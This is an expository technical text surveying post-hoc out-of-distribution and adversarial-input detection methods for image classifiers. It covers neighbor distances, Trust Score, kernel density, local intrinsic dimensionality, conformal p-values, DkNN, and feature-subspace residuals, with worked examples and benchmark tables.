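Scaling the feature vectors to unit length lowered the FPR95 by 61 percentage points on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. ID inputs tend to have longer feature vectors than OOD inputs, and two long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. Suppose that all stored vectors have length 10. An ID input also has length 10, and the cosine of the angle to its $k$-th neighbor is 0.5. An OOD input has length 3 and a cosine of 0.3. The unscaled distances are $\sqrt{100+100-100} = 10$ for the ID input and $\sqrt{100+9-18} \approx 9.5$ for the OOD input, so the OOD input looks more normal. After scaling, the distances are 1.00 and 1.18, so the ID input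 correctly looks more normal.

The distance is also an estimate of density. If $k$ of the $n$ stored examples lie within $r_k$ of the input, the density of training features there is roughly

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{k}{c\,n\,r_k(x)^{m-1}}$$

where $m$ is the number of features and $c$ is a constant. The exponent is $m-1$ because vectors of unit length lie on the surface of a sphere. Sun and colleagues use this to show that a threshold on $r_k$ is equivalent to a threshold on the estimated probability of being ID. Their proof assumes that OOD inputs are spread evenly over the regions where training features are rare. Near-OOD inputs are unlikely to fit this assumption, since their features can fall where training features are common.

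### Choosing k and storing the examples

A few odd training examples can make an OOD input look normal when $k$ is very small, while a very large $k$ extends the search beyond the examples that resemble the input. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) uses 50 for its CIFAR experiments and 200 for ImageNet.

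In the density formula, $k$ and $n$ appear only as the ratio $k/n$, so a detector that stores fewer examples should use a proportionally smaller $k$. When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the ImageNet training images and reduced $k$ from 1,000 to 10, the average FPR95 was 54.3%, compared with 54.7% for the full set.

This saves a lot of memory. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features for each, so the full set takes about 10.5 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The class means and covariance matrix of the Mahalanobis score take about 25 megabytes. Search time is a smaller problem. In the ResNet-50 tests, the maximum softmax probability and the search over 1% of the images each took 7.0 milliseconds per image, the full neighbor search took 10.3, and the Mahalanobis detector took 35.8. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution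 Scoring* (2026) notes that the extra time matters more for small, fast networks. Its detectors generally store features at 16-bit precision, and one variant searches only the predicted class. On a subset of ImageNet, this variant took less than 5% longer than the energy score.

### Detection results

On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet in the usual way, Sun and colleagues found these FPR95 values:

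| OOD data | Mahalanobis | Energy | k-th nearest neighbor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| iNaturalist (plants) | 97.0% | 55.7% | 59.8% |
| SUN (scenes) | 98.5% | 59.3% | 68.9% |
| Places (scenes) | 98.4% | 64.9% | 78.2% |
| Textures | 55.8% | 53.7% | 10.9% |
| Average | 87.4% | 58.4% | 54.7% |

The neighbor score outperformed the Mahalanobis score on all four datasets. Its average FPR95 was also better than energy's, but only because of its result on Textures, and its average AUROC was slightly lower (0.844 against 0.862). On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the neighbor score had a lower average FPR95 than the Mahalanobis score (29.2% against 37.9%), although the Mahalanobis score did better on three of the five OOD datasets.

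The paper's main result is a reduction of 24.8 percentage points in FPR95 on ImageNet, from 63.2% with a Mahalanobis detector to 38.5% with the neighbor score. Both figures come from a network trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of each class together. Someone who has to use an ordinary frozen classifier can't benefit from that training.

The neighbor score has also done well on features from large pretrained encoders. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested it on DINOv2, an image encoder pretrained without labels, with ImageNet as the ID data. The neighbor score had an average FPR95 of 28.3% over four OOD datasets, compared with 46.2% for the maximum logit.

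However, in a broader comparison, the neighbor score was not the best on any network. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 post-hoc scores on eight networks, including classifiers built on frozen DINOv2 and DINOv3 encoders, the larger with 6.7 billion parameters. Their OOD data are 655 images from ImageNet's own validation set that show none of its 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish, labeled "electric ray". A version of the Mahalanobis score with features scaled to unit length had the lowest FPR95 on six of the eight networks, so part of the neighbor score's early lead over the Mahalanobis score probably came from scaling the features. Even the best combination, DINOv3 with the relative version of Mahalanobis++, accepted 64.4% of the OOD images. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without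 Fine-Tuning* suggests that the choice between local and global scores may also matter less as encoders grow.

### Trust Score

A short distance to the training data does not show that the predicted class is right, because the nearby examples may belong to another class. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, designed Trust Score to find such errors. Let $d_c(x)$ be the distance from the input to the closest stored example of class $c$, and $\hat y$ the class the network predicts. Then

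$$\xi(x) = \frac{\min_{c \neq \hat y} d_c(x)}{d_{\hat y}(x)}$$

A value below 1 means another class is closer than the predicted one. To keep outliers from distorting the distances, Jiang and colleagues first remove a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples in each class, starting with those farthest from their tenth-nearest neighbor in that class.

Suppose that there is one feature, and that the classes A and B each have one stored example, at 0 and 10.

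| Feature value | Predicted class | Distance to A | Distance to B | Trust Score |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | A | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | B | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 4 | A | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| −20 | A | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |

The input at −20 gets the same score as an input between the two classes, even though its distance to the nearest example is twice the distance between the classes. If the network predicts the nearer class, a threshold of 1.5 accepts every value from −20 to 4 on A's side. The ratio falls toward 1 as an input moves farther away, so any threshold above 1 eventually rejects it, but a threshold of 1.1 accepts values down to −100. The plain nearest-neighbor distance would easily separate the input at −20 from the others.

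Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the shape of the classes and with enough data, a low Trust Score means the network disagrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best possible classifier for the data. Where classes overlap, even this classifier makes errors, so a high score does not guarantee a correct prediction.

In their experiments, Trust Score detected errors better than the classifier's own confidence did on five datasets with relatively few features. It gave little or no improvement on images from MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN and CIFAR-10, and they describe the CIFAR-100 result as essentially negative. Changing the layer or the filtering made little difference. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine confidence scores, including Trust Score, on six medical image datasets. None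 of the alternatives consistently outperformed the softmax baseline at detecting errors.

### Kernel density

Kernel density uses all the stored examples of the predicted class and gives nearby ones more weight. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, proposed it for adversarial examples. If $X_{\hat y}$ is the set of training examples of the predicted class, the score is

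$$K(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_{\hat y}} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h(x)-h(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

A low value marks the input as suspicious. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how far each training example's influence extends. At a distance of 1, an example adds 0.93 to the sum if $\sigma = 3.79$, but less than a millionth if $\sigma = 0.26$. A bandwidth that is too small leaves gaps in the estimate between training examples, while one that is too large blurs over real gaps in the data.

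The method assumes that an attack can push an image across the decision boundary without making it resemble the new class. Feinman and colleagues followed a few digits through the steps of an iterative attack. The density under the true class fell while the density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the point where the prediction changed. They therefore expected density to fail to detect attacks that move an image very close to training examples of the wrong class.

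To cover such cases, they added a second signal, the variation in the network's output when random units are switched off. This requires a network trained with dropout. When an iterative attack continued well past the decision boundary on CIFAR-10, density fell for 98.8% of the images, but variation rose for only 4.0%. A logistic regression on both signals had an overall AUROC of 0.855 on CIFAR-10 across several attacks.

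### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Two inputs can have the same density around them but differently arranged neighbors. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, use how quickly the number of neighbors grows with distance. In a space of $d$ dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by $2^d$, so the growth rate reveals the dimension. If $F(r)$ is the probability that a random training example lies within distance $r$ of the input, the local intrinsic dimensionality is

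$$\mathrm{LID} = \lim_{r\to 0} \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}$$

With $F(r)$ proportional to $r^d$, the formula gives exactly $d$. In practice, Ma and colleagues estimate it from the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbors:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}} = \frac{k}{\ln(r_k/r_1) + \ln(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \ln(r_k/r_k)}$$

For four neighbors at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimate is about 1.7. For neighbors at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, it is about 12.5, although the distance to the fourth neighbor is the same.

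Ma and colleagues expected adversarial examples to resemble the second case. They assumed that normal images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. An attack can change every pixel, so it probably moves the image slightly off this surface. The image then has no very close neighbors, and its nearest ones probably come from several parts of the data. These neighbors spread over more dimensions than the neighbors of a normal image.

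The detector computes the estimate at every layer and uses a logistic regression, trained on normal, noisy and adversarial images, to combine the results. On a CIFAR-10 network, its AUROC was 0.989 for an optimization-based attack, compared with 0.914 for kernel density, and 0.824 for the fast gradient method, compared with 0.649.

To save time, Ma and colleagues search for neighbors in a random batch of only 100 training images. For CIFAR-10 they use $k=20$, but such a batch contains about ten images of each class, so the neighbors usually have to come from at least two classes and the estimate is hardly local. They acknowledge that the estimator is unstable on samples this small, and batches of 1,000 gave better detection.

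The detector's performance also depends on the attack. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) found in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* that its detection rate on CIFAR-10 fell by about half when the same kind of attack was set to produce more confident errors, even with the detector trained on matching examples. Training it on a mixture of confidence levels did not help, and it did poorly on adversarial examples made using a different network.

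### Dimension, class size and wrong labels

Distances become less informative as the number of features grows. For $m$ independent Gaussian features, the squared distance between two random vectors has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/m}$ times its mean. This ratio is 100% for two features but only about 3% for 2,048, so the nearest example is hardly closer than the rest. Real features are correlated, which makes the problem less severe. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for data near a lower-dimensional surface, their method's error in estimating class regions depends on the dimension of that surface. *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) proposes using only a subset of relevant features, but the network has to learn this subset during training.

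High dimension also produces "hubs", which are examples that appear among the neighbors of unusually many others (*scikit-hubness*, 2019). A mislabeled hub could therefore distort the Trust Score of many inputs.

Uneven class sizes can also make ID inputs from small classes look out-of-distribution. If a class has 100 training images and $k=200$, at least half of an input's 200 neighbors must come from other classes. The local outlier factor, an older method, compares the density around an input with the density around its neighbors, which should help with uneven density. But on Sun and colleagues' contrastively trained CIFAR-10 network, it had an average FPR95 of 40.1%, compared with 11.1% for the plain neighbor distance. CIFAR-10's classes are equal in size, so this comparison does not test the case where the correction should help most.

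A small reference set can be enough if the network has learned from much more data. Sun and colleagues' 1% sample contained about 13 images per class, but the network had trained on all of ImageNet. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes a detector that needs only a few normal images. It stores DINOv2 features for every patch of these images, measures the distance from each patch of a new image to its nearest stored patch, and averages the largest 1% of these distances. For networks trained on little data, *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) measures neighbor distances between logits instead of features.

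Wrong labels affect Trust Score directly. Suppose the network correctly predicts "dog", and the nearest training images labeled "dog" and "cat" are at distances 1 and 6. The score is 6, but a training image of a dog mislabeled "cat" at distance 0.5 would reduce it to 0.5. The filter may remove this image, since it is probably far from the real cats, but a group of similar mislabeled dogs could remain.

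The k-th-nearest-neighbor score does not use labels, but it is less accurate when the network was trained on wrong ones. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators. The score's AUROC was 0.936 with clean labels, 0.901 when 9% were wrong and 0.863 when 40% were wrong. The stored images were the same each time, so the drop came from the features the network had learned.

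## Non-conformity and conformal p-values

A neighbor distance of 1.18 is hard to interpret without knowing how often ID inputs have distances that large. Conformal prediction estimates this by ranking a new input's score among those of held-out ID examples. The rank gives a p-value, which puts all scores on the same scale.

### From a rank to a p-value

A non-conformity measure $\alpha(x,y)$ scores how poorly an input $x$ with a proposed label $y$ fits earlier labeled examples. One example is the distance from $x$ to the nearest training example of class $y$. Papernot and McDaniel (2018) explain in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* that the original form of conformal prediction required training the classifier from scratch for every new input. Inductive conformal prediction avoids this by using a calibration set of $n$ labeled ID examples that were not used to train the network.

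The detector first computes the non-conformity $\alpha_i$ of each calibration example with its true label. For a new input $x$ and a candidate label $y$, the p-value is then

$$p_y(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : \alpha_i \ge \alpha(x,y)\}}{n+1}$$

A p-value of 0.04 means about 4% of in-distribution examples fit their own labels at least as poorly as the new input fits label $y$.

The method assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new input is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. If the new input is ID and $y$ is its true label, its non-conformity is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. Therefore, for any threshold $t$,

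$$P\big(p_y(x) \le t\big) \le t$$

This bound on false alarms holds for any non-conformity measure and any calibration set size, and it does not require the features to follow a particular distribution, such as a Gaussian. It applies only to ID inputs, so it does not guarantee that OOD inputs or adversarial examples will get low p-values.

The added 1 in the formula counts the new input itself. Suppose there are 100 calibration examples, no ties, and a threshold of 0.05. Without the added 1, the detector flags an ID input if it ranks in the top six of 101, which happens 5.9% of the time. With it, the input must rank in the top five, and the rate is 4.95%. The added 1 also rules out a p-value of exactly zero, which a finite calibration set could never justify, as *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) points out.

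The training process behind the measure must also be independent of the calibration data, as *ConfHit* (2026) states. Calibrating the scores in the previous sections on training images would violate this condition. Each stored image is its own nearest neighbor, at distance zero, so new ID images would look anomalous compared with the calibration images.

### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

Papernot and McDaniel applied this framework to the labels of neighboring training examples. They reasoned that a prediction has good support if the network processes the input much as it processed training examples of the predicted class, at every layer. Their method, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (DkNN), works as follows:

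1. Run the input through the frozen network and record the activations at each of its $L$ layers.
2. At each layer $\ell$, find the set $N_\ell(x)$ of the $k$ training examples with the most similar activations.
3. For each candidate label $j$, count the neighbors across all layers that have a different label:

$$\alpha(x,j) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \#\{i \in N_\ell(x) : y_i \ne j\}$$

4. Turn each count into a p-value using the calibration set.
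5. Predict the label with the largest p-value. This p-value is the credibility, and 1 minus the second-largest p-value is the confidence.

Similarity here means the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors. Early layers can have tens of thousands of activations, so Papernot and McDaniel use a fast approximate search.

Suppose a digit classifier has three layers, $k$ is 5, and the input is a handwritten letter. The letter's 15 neighbors are 3s, 5s and 8s, and the calibration set has 100 digits.

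| | Label 3 | Label 5 | Label 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neighbors at layer 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Neighbors at layer 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Neighbors at layer 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Disagreeing neighbors, out of 15 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Calibration inputs with at least as many | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| p-value without the correction | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| p-value with the correction | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.030 |

DkNN predicts a 3. The original method leaves out the finite-sample correction, so the credibility is 4/100, or 0.04. With the correction it is 5/101, or just under 0.05.

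Without the correction, the confidence is $1 - 0.03 = 0.97$. This high value means only that the other labels have little support. Label 3 also has little support, which is why Papernot and McDaniel use credibility to detect unfamiliar inputs.

The false-alarm guarantee also holds for credibility. Credibility is the largest p-value among all labels, so it is never below the p-value of the true label. With the correction, an ID input therefore has a credibility of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time.

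### The 2018 tests on OOD inputs

Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN on small convolutional networks that classified MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers and GTSRB traffic signs, which have 43 classes. They used 75 neighbors per layer and held out 750 test images for calibration, or 850 for the traffic signs. Replacing the network's own predictions with those of DkNN hardly changed accuracy, which went from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST, from 90.6% to 90.9% on SVHN and from 93.4% to 93.6% on GTSRB.

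For the digit and house-number networks, they compared average credibility with average maximum softmax probability (MSP) on unfamiliar inputs, including NotMNIST, which consists of the letters A to J in computer fonts.

| Network | Unfamiliar inputs | Average credibility | Average MSP |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| MNIST | NotMNIST letters | 6% | 33% |
| MNIST | MNIST digits rotated by 45° | 9% | 31% |
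| SVHN | CIFAR-10 objects | 15% | 52% |
| SVHN | House numbers rotated by 45° | 18% | 33% |

The paper's introduction summarizes these results as a credibility below 10%, compared with 20% to 50% for the softmax. This is true of the MNIST network, but credibility on the SVHN network averaged 15% and 18%. The rotated images belong to classes the networks were trained on, so they would count as ID inputs with a shifted appearance in a benchmark such as OpenOOD.

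A score with a low average on unfamiliar inputs may still detect them poorly, because familiar inputs may score low too. On ordinary test images, the MSP was almost always above 0.8, while credibility was spread across its range on harder data such as SVHN, as valid p-values should be. Some of the gap in the table therefore comes from the different scales. Raising every MSP to the fourth power would also lower its average on OOD inputs without changing which inputs a detector could separate.

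In *How to know when machine learning does not know*, Papernot and Frosst recount these experiments and describe credibility as low on all the NotMNIST letters. They add that the network is unchanged and that they do not claim it is robust to adversarial examples.

Credibility was useful for checking dataset labels. Papernot and McDaniel searched for test images where DkNN gave high credibility to a label other than the official one. In the MNIST and SVHN images they found, the official label was wrong or debatable, as with a 4 labeled "9".

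### Later tests of DkNN

A fairer comparison sets each detector's threshold so that all of them accept the same share of ID inputs. *p-DkNN* (Dziedzic, Rabanser, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) does this with thresholds that accept about 96% of clean test images for MNIST and about 90% for the other datasets. The table shows the share of OOD images that each detector wrongly accepted. FashionMNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and p-DkNN is the paper's revised method.

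| Training data | OOD data | MSP | DkNN | p-DkNN |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | NotMNIST | 20.0% | 23.5% | 18.2% |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 6.8% | 30.0% | 17.0% |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 77.4% | 41.4% | 40.5% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 74.8% | 44.1% | 16.1% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 52.1% | 32.2% | 37.5% |
| SVHN | GTSRB | 54.5% | 33.0% | 36.2% |
| GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | 16.9% | 28.1% | 26.9% |
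| GTSRB | SVHN | 21.4% | 30.9% | 28.7% |

DkNN was clearly better than the MSP for the FashionMNIST and SVHN networks, but worse for the MNIST and traffic-sign networks. On MNIST against NotMNIST, DkNN accepted slightly more of the NotMNIST letters than the MSP did, although average credibility had looked much better than average MSP on this pair in 2018.

DkNN counts the labels of neighbors but ignores their distances, unlike the k-th-neighbor distance of Sun and colleagues, so it can accept points far from the training data. Dziedzic and colleagues showed this with a small network trained on three clusters of points in a plane, centered at (3, 3), (13, 3) and (5, 7). DkNN accepted every test point around (23, 3), ten standard deviations beyond the nearest cluster, probably because all the neighbors of such a point belong to the same class, which makes its credibility as high as possible.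 The MSP also accepted every point, while Trust Score, which uses distances, accepted 4%.

Dziedzic and colleagues call DkNN's uncertainty estimate "not statistically well-founded". This seems too harsh about false alarms, since the conformal guarantee applies to credibility once the correction is added. But the guarantee does not limit how often OOD inputs are accepted, which they consider the more dangerous error.

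p-DkNN rejects an input by default. At each layer, it measures the distances from the input to the nearest held-out examples of each class and tests statistically whether one class is closer than the others. It accepts the input only if the combined evidence is significant, so a low p-value is a reason to accept. An input far from every class can still be clearly closest to one of them, so p-DkNN also rejects inputs that lie too far outside the region spanned by the predicted class.

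The revised method accepted none of the distant points and fewer OOD images than DkNN in six of the eight pairings. However, the MSP did better than p-DkNN in three of them. A strict version of p-DkNN rejected 10% of clean MNIST images, although the classifier gets about 99% of such images right. In a separate comparison on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, p-DkNN was slightly worse than DkNN at detecting OOD inputs.

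### Calibrating any score

Conformal p-values do not depend on counting neighbors. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compute them from any outlier score. If $a(x)$ is a score for which high values are suspicious, then

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : a(x_i) \ge a(x)\}}{n+1}$$

The non-conformity score $a(x)$ could be the energy, the distance to the $k$-th neighbor or the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. The MSP needs a minus sign because its low values are suspicious. If 19 of 999 calibration images have an energy at least as high as the new image's, the new image's p-value is $(19 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.02$.

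Calibration preserves the order of the inputs, apart from possible ties, so it cannot make a weak score better at separating ID from OOD inputs. Flagging inputs with p-values of 0.05 or less is almost the same as the usual practice of choosing a threshold that 95% of held-out ID inputs pass. Conformal p-values add an exact statement about false alarms that holds with a finite calibration set.

That statement is an average over possible calibration sets, and a user has only one. With $\ell = \lfloor (n+1)t \rfloor$ and a continuous score, the actual false-alarm rate for a particular calibration set follows a beta distribution:

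$$\mathrm{FPR} \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\ell,\ n+1-\ell)$$

With 100 calibration examples and a threshold of 0.1, the actual false-alarm rate exceeds 15% for about one calibration set in 18. With 1,600 examples, the rate is very unlikely to exceed 12%. Lower thresholds need more data. Even with 1,600 examples, a threshold of 0.01 can easily produce a rate above 1.5%.

Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked the formula on the more than 530,000 extra images in SVHN. They split these into 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images each and measured the false-alarm rate for each set on the remaining images. The rates closely matched the predicted distribution.

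Bates and colleagues also offer a stricter p-value to protect against an unlucky calibration set. The adjustment raises every p-value enough to keep the false-alarm rate within the limit at all thresholds at once for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration examples, one version raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. The larger p-values make the detector miss more outliers.

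Novello and colleagues applied a similar correction to the AUROC of 18 post-hoc scores on ResNet-18 networks, chosen to have a 99% probability of not underestimating the underlying false-alarm rates. It usually lowered the AUROC by 0.01 to 0.02. For near-OOD detection on CIFAR-100, the AUROC of the maximum logit fell from 0.810 to 0.796 and that of the MSP from 0.804 to 0.789. These drops are larger than the difference between the two scores, but the correction affects both about equally, so it does little to change their order.

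### Valid p-values can be useless

A detector can have valid p-values and still be no better than chance at separating OOD inputs from ID inputs. For example, a detector that gives each input a random score flags 5% of ID inputs at a threshold of 0.05, but it also flags only 5% of OOD inputs. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) notes that controlling false alarms often reduces the power to detect, a trade-off familiar from classical statistics.

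Real scores can come close to this extreme. Bates and colleagues used the same standard outlier detector, an isolation forest, on seven tabular datasets and aimed to keep false alarms to at most 20% of all alarms on average. The detector caught 98% of the outliers in the Shuttle data, 68% of credit card frauds, 18% of the outliers in the mammography data and none in the ALOI data.

Conformal prediction sets have the same problem. Such a set contains every label whose p-value is above the threshold, so at a threshold of 0.005 it includes the true label of an ID input at least 99.5% of the time. On a CIFAR-10 network, Novello and colleagues found that the average set contained 1.85 labels with a Mahalanobis score and 2.44 with the softmax. With a score based on correlations between activations, the sets were almost uninformative, containing an average of 9.57 of the ten possible labels.

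### Uneven false alarms

When the overall false-alarm rate is 5%, the rate for particular kinds of ID input can be much higher. One remedy is to calibrate separately within groups, such as the predicted classes. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) does this for a network that classifies astronomical spectra, but at a threshold of 0.05, the false-alarm rate among normal spectra with high anomaly scores was still closer to 25%.

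Groups can also be based on properties other than class. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) studied a frozen object detector, which draws a box around each object and labels it. They computed a Mahalanobis score from the features inside each box. With one calibration set for all boxes and a threshold of 0.05, the false-alarm rate on PASCAL-VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, ranged from 0.05% to 20.1% depending on the size of the box and whether it touched the edge of the image.

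They then compared each box only with calibration boxes of similar size and the same contact with the edge, after removing any remaining trend with size. False-alarm rates now ranged from 0.8% to 7.5%, and the average AUROC over two OOD datasets rose from 0.742 to 0.930.

AUROC can improve here because calibrating within groups changes the order of inputs from different groups. Suppose ID objects average a distance of 10 in small boxes and 0 in large ones, and OOD objects average 2 more in each. A single ranking would then rate an OOD object in a large box as more normal than almost any ID object in a small box. Ranking within each box size removes this error.

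The remaining excess, 7.5% instead of 5%, may be due to imperfect exchangeability. The calibration boxes came from images on which the object detector had trained, and boxes in the same image are not independent. One can check the calibration by computing p-values for fresh ID data, which should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A surplus of low values means too many false alarms.

### Testing many inputs at once

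When OOD inputs are rare, most alarms can be false, as in the base-rate example in the first section. With p-values, one can limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms.

The standard method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. To keep the false discovery rate at or below $q$ for $m$ inputs, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $r$ for which

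$$p_{(r)} \le \frac{r\,q}{m}$$

It then flags the $r$ inputs with the smallest p-values. Conformal p-values are not independent, because they all use the same calibration set, but Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still works on average over calibration sets. The dependence does make other methods fail, such as Fisher's method, which combines many p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers. If the batch is three times as large as the calibration set and both are large, its false-alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the nominal 5%.

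The size of the calibration set also limits what the procedure can flag, since no p-value can be smaller than $1/(n+1)$. With 10,000 inputs and $q = 0.2$, flagging 100 inputs requires p-values of at most 0.002, which takes at least 499 calibration examples. Flagging only one input requires a p-value of at most 0.00002, which takes at least 49,999 calibration examples, however extreme the input's score. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2026) gives each input its own weight, which raises or lowers the p-value needed to flag it. Its theory also relies on exchangeability.

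## Residuals of features outside the main subspace

The word "residual" has two meanings in research on detection. A prediction residual is the difference between a prediction's correctness, scored 1 or 0, and the classifier's confidence in it, and a second model can learn to estimate this difference. A feature residual is the part of a feature vector left over after projecting the vector onto a subspace. If the training features lie close to the subspace, a large feature residual suggests that a new input is adversarial or out-of-distribution.

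### Feature directions that the logits ignore

When there are more features than classes, some changes to the features leave every logit the same, as the first section noted. The directions of these changes make up the null space of $W^{\top}$. For any vector $v$ in it,

$$W^{\top}v = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad W^{\top}(h+v) + b = W^{\top}h + b$$

*Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) gives the example of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The network has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so at least 1,048 independent directions in feature space leave the logits unchanged.

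A network with three features and two classes might use the first two features as its logits. The feature vectors $(3, 1, 0)$ and $(3, 1, 9)$ then both give logits of 3 and 1, so every score computed from the logits alone is the same for both, including the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and the energy.

Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, illustrated the problem by adding strong noise to an image without changing the network's output, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. Their null space analysis (NuSA) score measures how much of the feature vector affects the logits:

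$$\mathrm{NuSA}(x) = \frac{\lVert P_W h\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

Here $P_W$ projects onto the directions that the logits depend on. The score is the cosine of the angle between the feature vector and this subspace, and a low value marks the input as suspicious. The score is 1 for the feature vector $(3, 1, 0)$ and 0.33 for $(3, 1, 9)$.

Cook and colleagues also added the NuSA ratio to the training loss, so it was not originally a post-hoc score. In their tests on CIFAR-10, with some classes held out as outliers, NuSA did worse than nearest-neighbor methods. Wang and colleagues later computed it on a frozen BiT, a variant of ResNet, trained on ImageNet. NuSA's AUROC on texture images was 0.955, higher than any logit or softmax score they tested. However, NuSA needs more features than classes. A ViT-B/16 vision transformer has 768 features for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so its final layer normally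 has no null space and NuSA equals 1 for every input.

### Distance from the principal subspace

A large null-space component is not necessarily unusual. If many training images have values around 9 in the third feature, $(3, 1, 9)$ may be perfectly normal despite its low NuSA. The Residual score of Wang and colleagues therefore takes its subspace from the training features instead of the weights:

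1. Shift the origin of the feature space so that the logits no longer need the offset $b$. The shifted features are $h' = h + (W^{\top})^{+}b$, where $^{+}$ denotes the pseudo-inverse.
2. Put the shifted features of the training images in the rows of a matrix $X$ and find the eigenvectors of $X^{\top}X$. Each eigenvalue measures how far the training features extend in that direction.
3. Keep the $D$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which span the principal subspace. Put the others in the columns of a matrix $R$.
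4. For a new input, measure the length of the part outside the principal subspace:

$$r(x) = \lVert R R^{\top}h'(x)\rVert$$

A large $r(x)$ marks the input as suspicious. Unlike the Mahalanobis score, the residual uses no class means. It ignores deviations along the main directions and weights all others equally. Low-variance directions also accounted for most of the detection performance when Kamoi and Kobayashi used the Mahalanobis score to detect house numbers.

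The directions in which features vary least are not necessarily the ones the classifier ignores. Moving a feature vector along one particular direction adds the same amount to every logit, which leaves the softmax unchanged. Zöngür and colleagues found that, on a ResNet-50, this direction aligned most closely with the direction of greatest variance, so the principal-subspace residual would miss deviations along it. They also measured the angle between the feature vectors of new and training images, using only part of the feature space. For far-OOD inputs, the AUROC was 0.922 in the null space and 0.716 in the low-variance directions. Because this test used angles, it does not directly compare NuSA with the Residual score.

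### Reconstruction error

The feature residual is also a reconstruction error, like the one an autoencoder produces. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a shorter code and then rebuilds the input from it. After training on normal data, it should rebuild unfamiliar inputs poorly. Principal component analysis (PCA) does the same using only linear steps. If the columns of $U$ are the main directions of the centered training features, the code for a centered feature vector $h$ is $U^{\top}h$ and the error is

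$$e(x) = \lVert h - UU^{\top}h\rVert$$

The feature residual, or reconstruction error, is the length of the part of $h$ outside the subspace. PCA picks the subspace that minimizes this error on the training data, as Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The residual uses features the classifier already computes, whereas an image autoencoder is a separate model that compares pixels. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (2020) was an early paper to use feature reconstruction error for OOD detection, with both linear and nonlinear subspaces.

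Differences in feature vector length can distort this error, as they can the Mahalanobis and neighbor distances. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes the plain PCA error as a weak detector and discusses an earlier correction that divides it by the feature length. The paper's method first transforms the features nonlinearly, so that the fitted region can be curved. When combined with other scores such as MSP and energy, this method did better than the corrected linear error on almost all OOD datasets.

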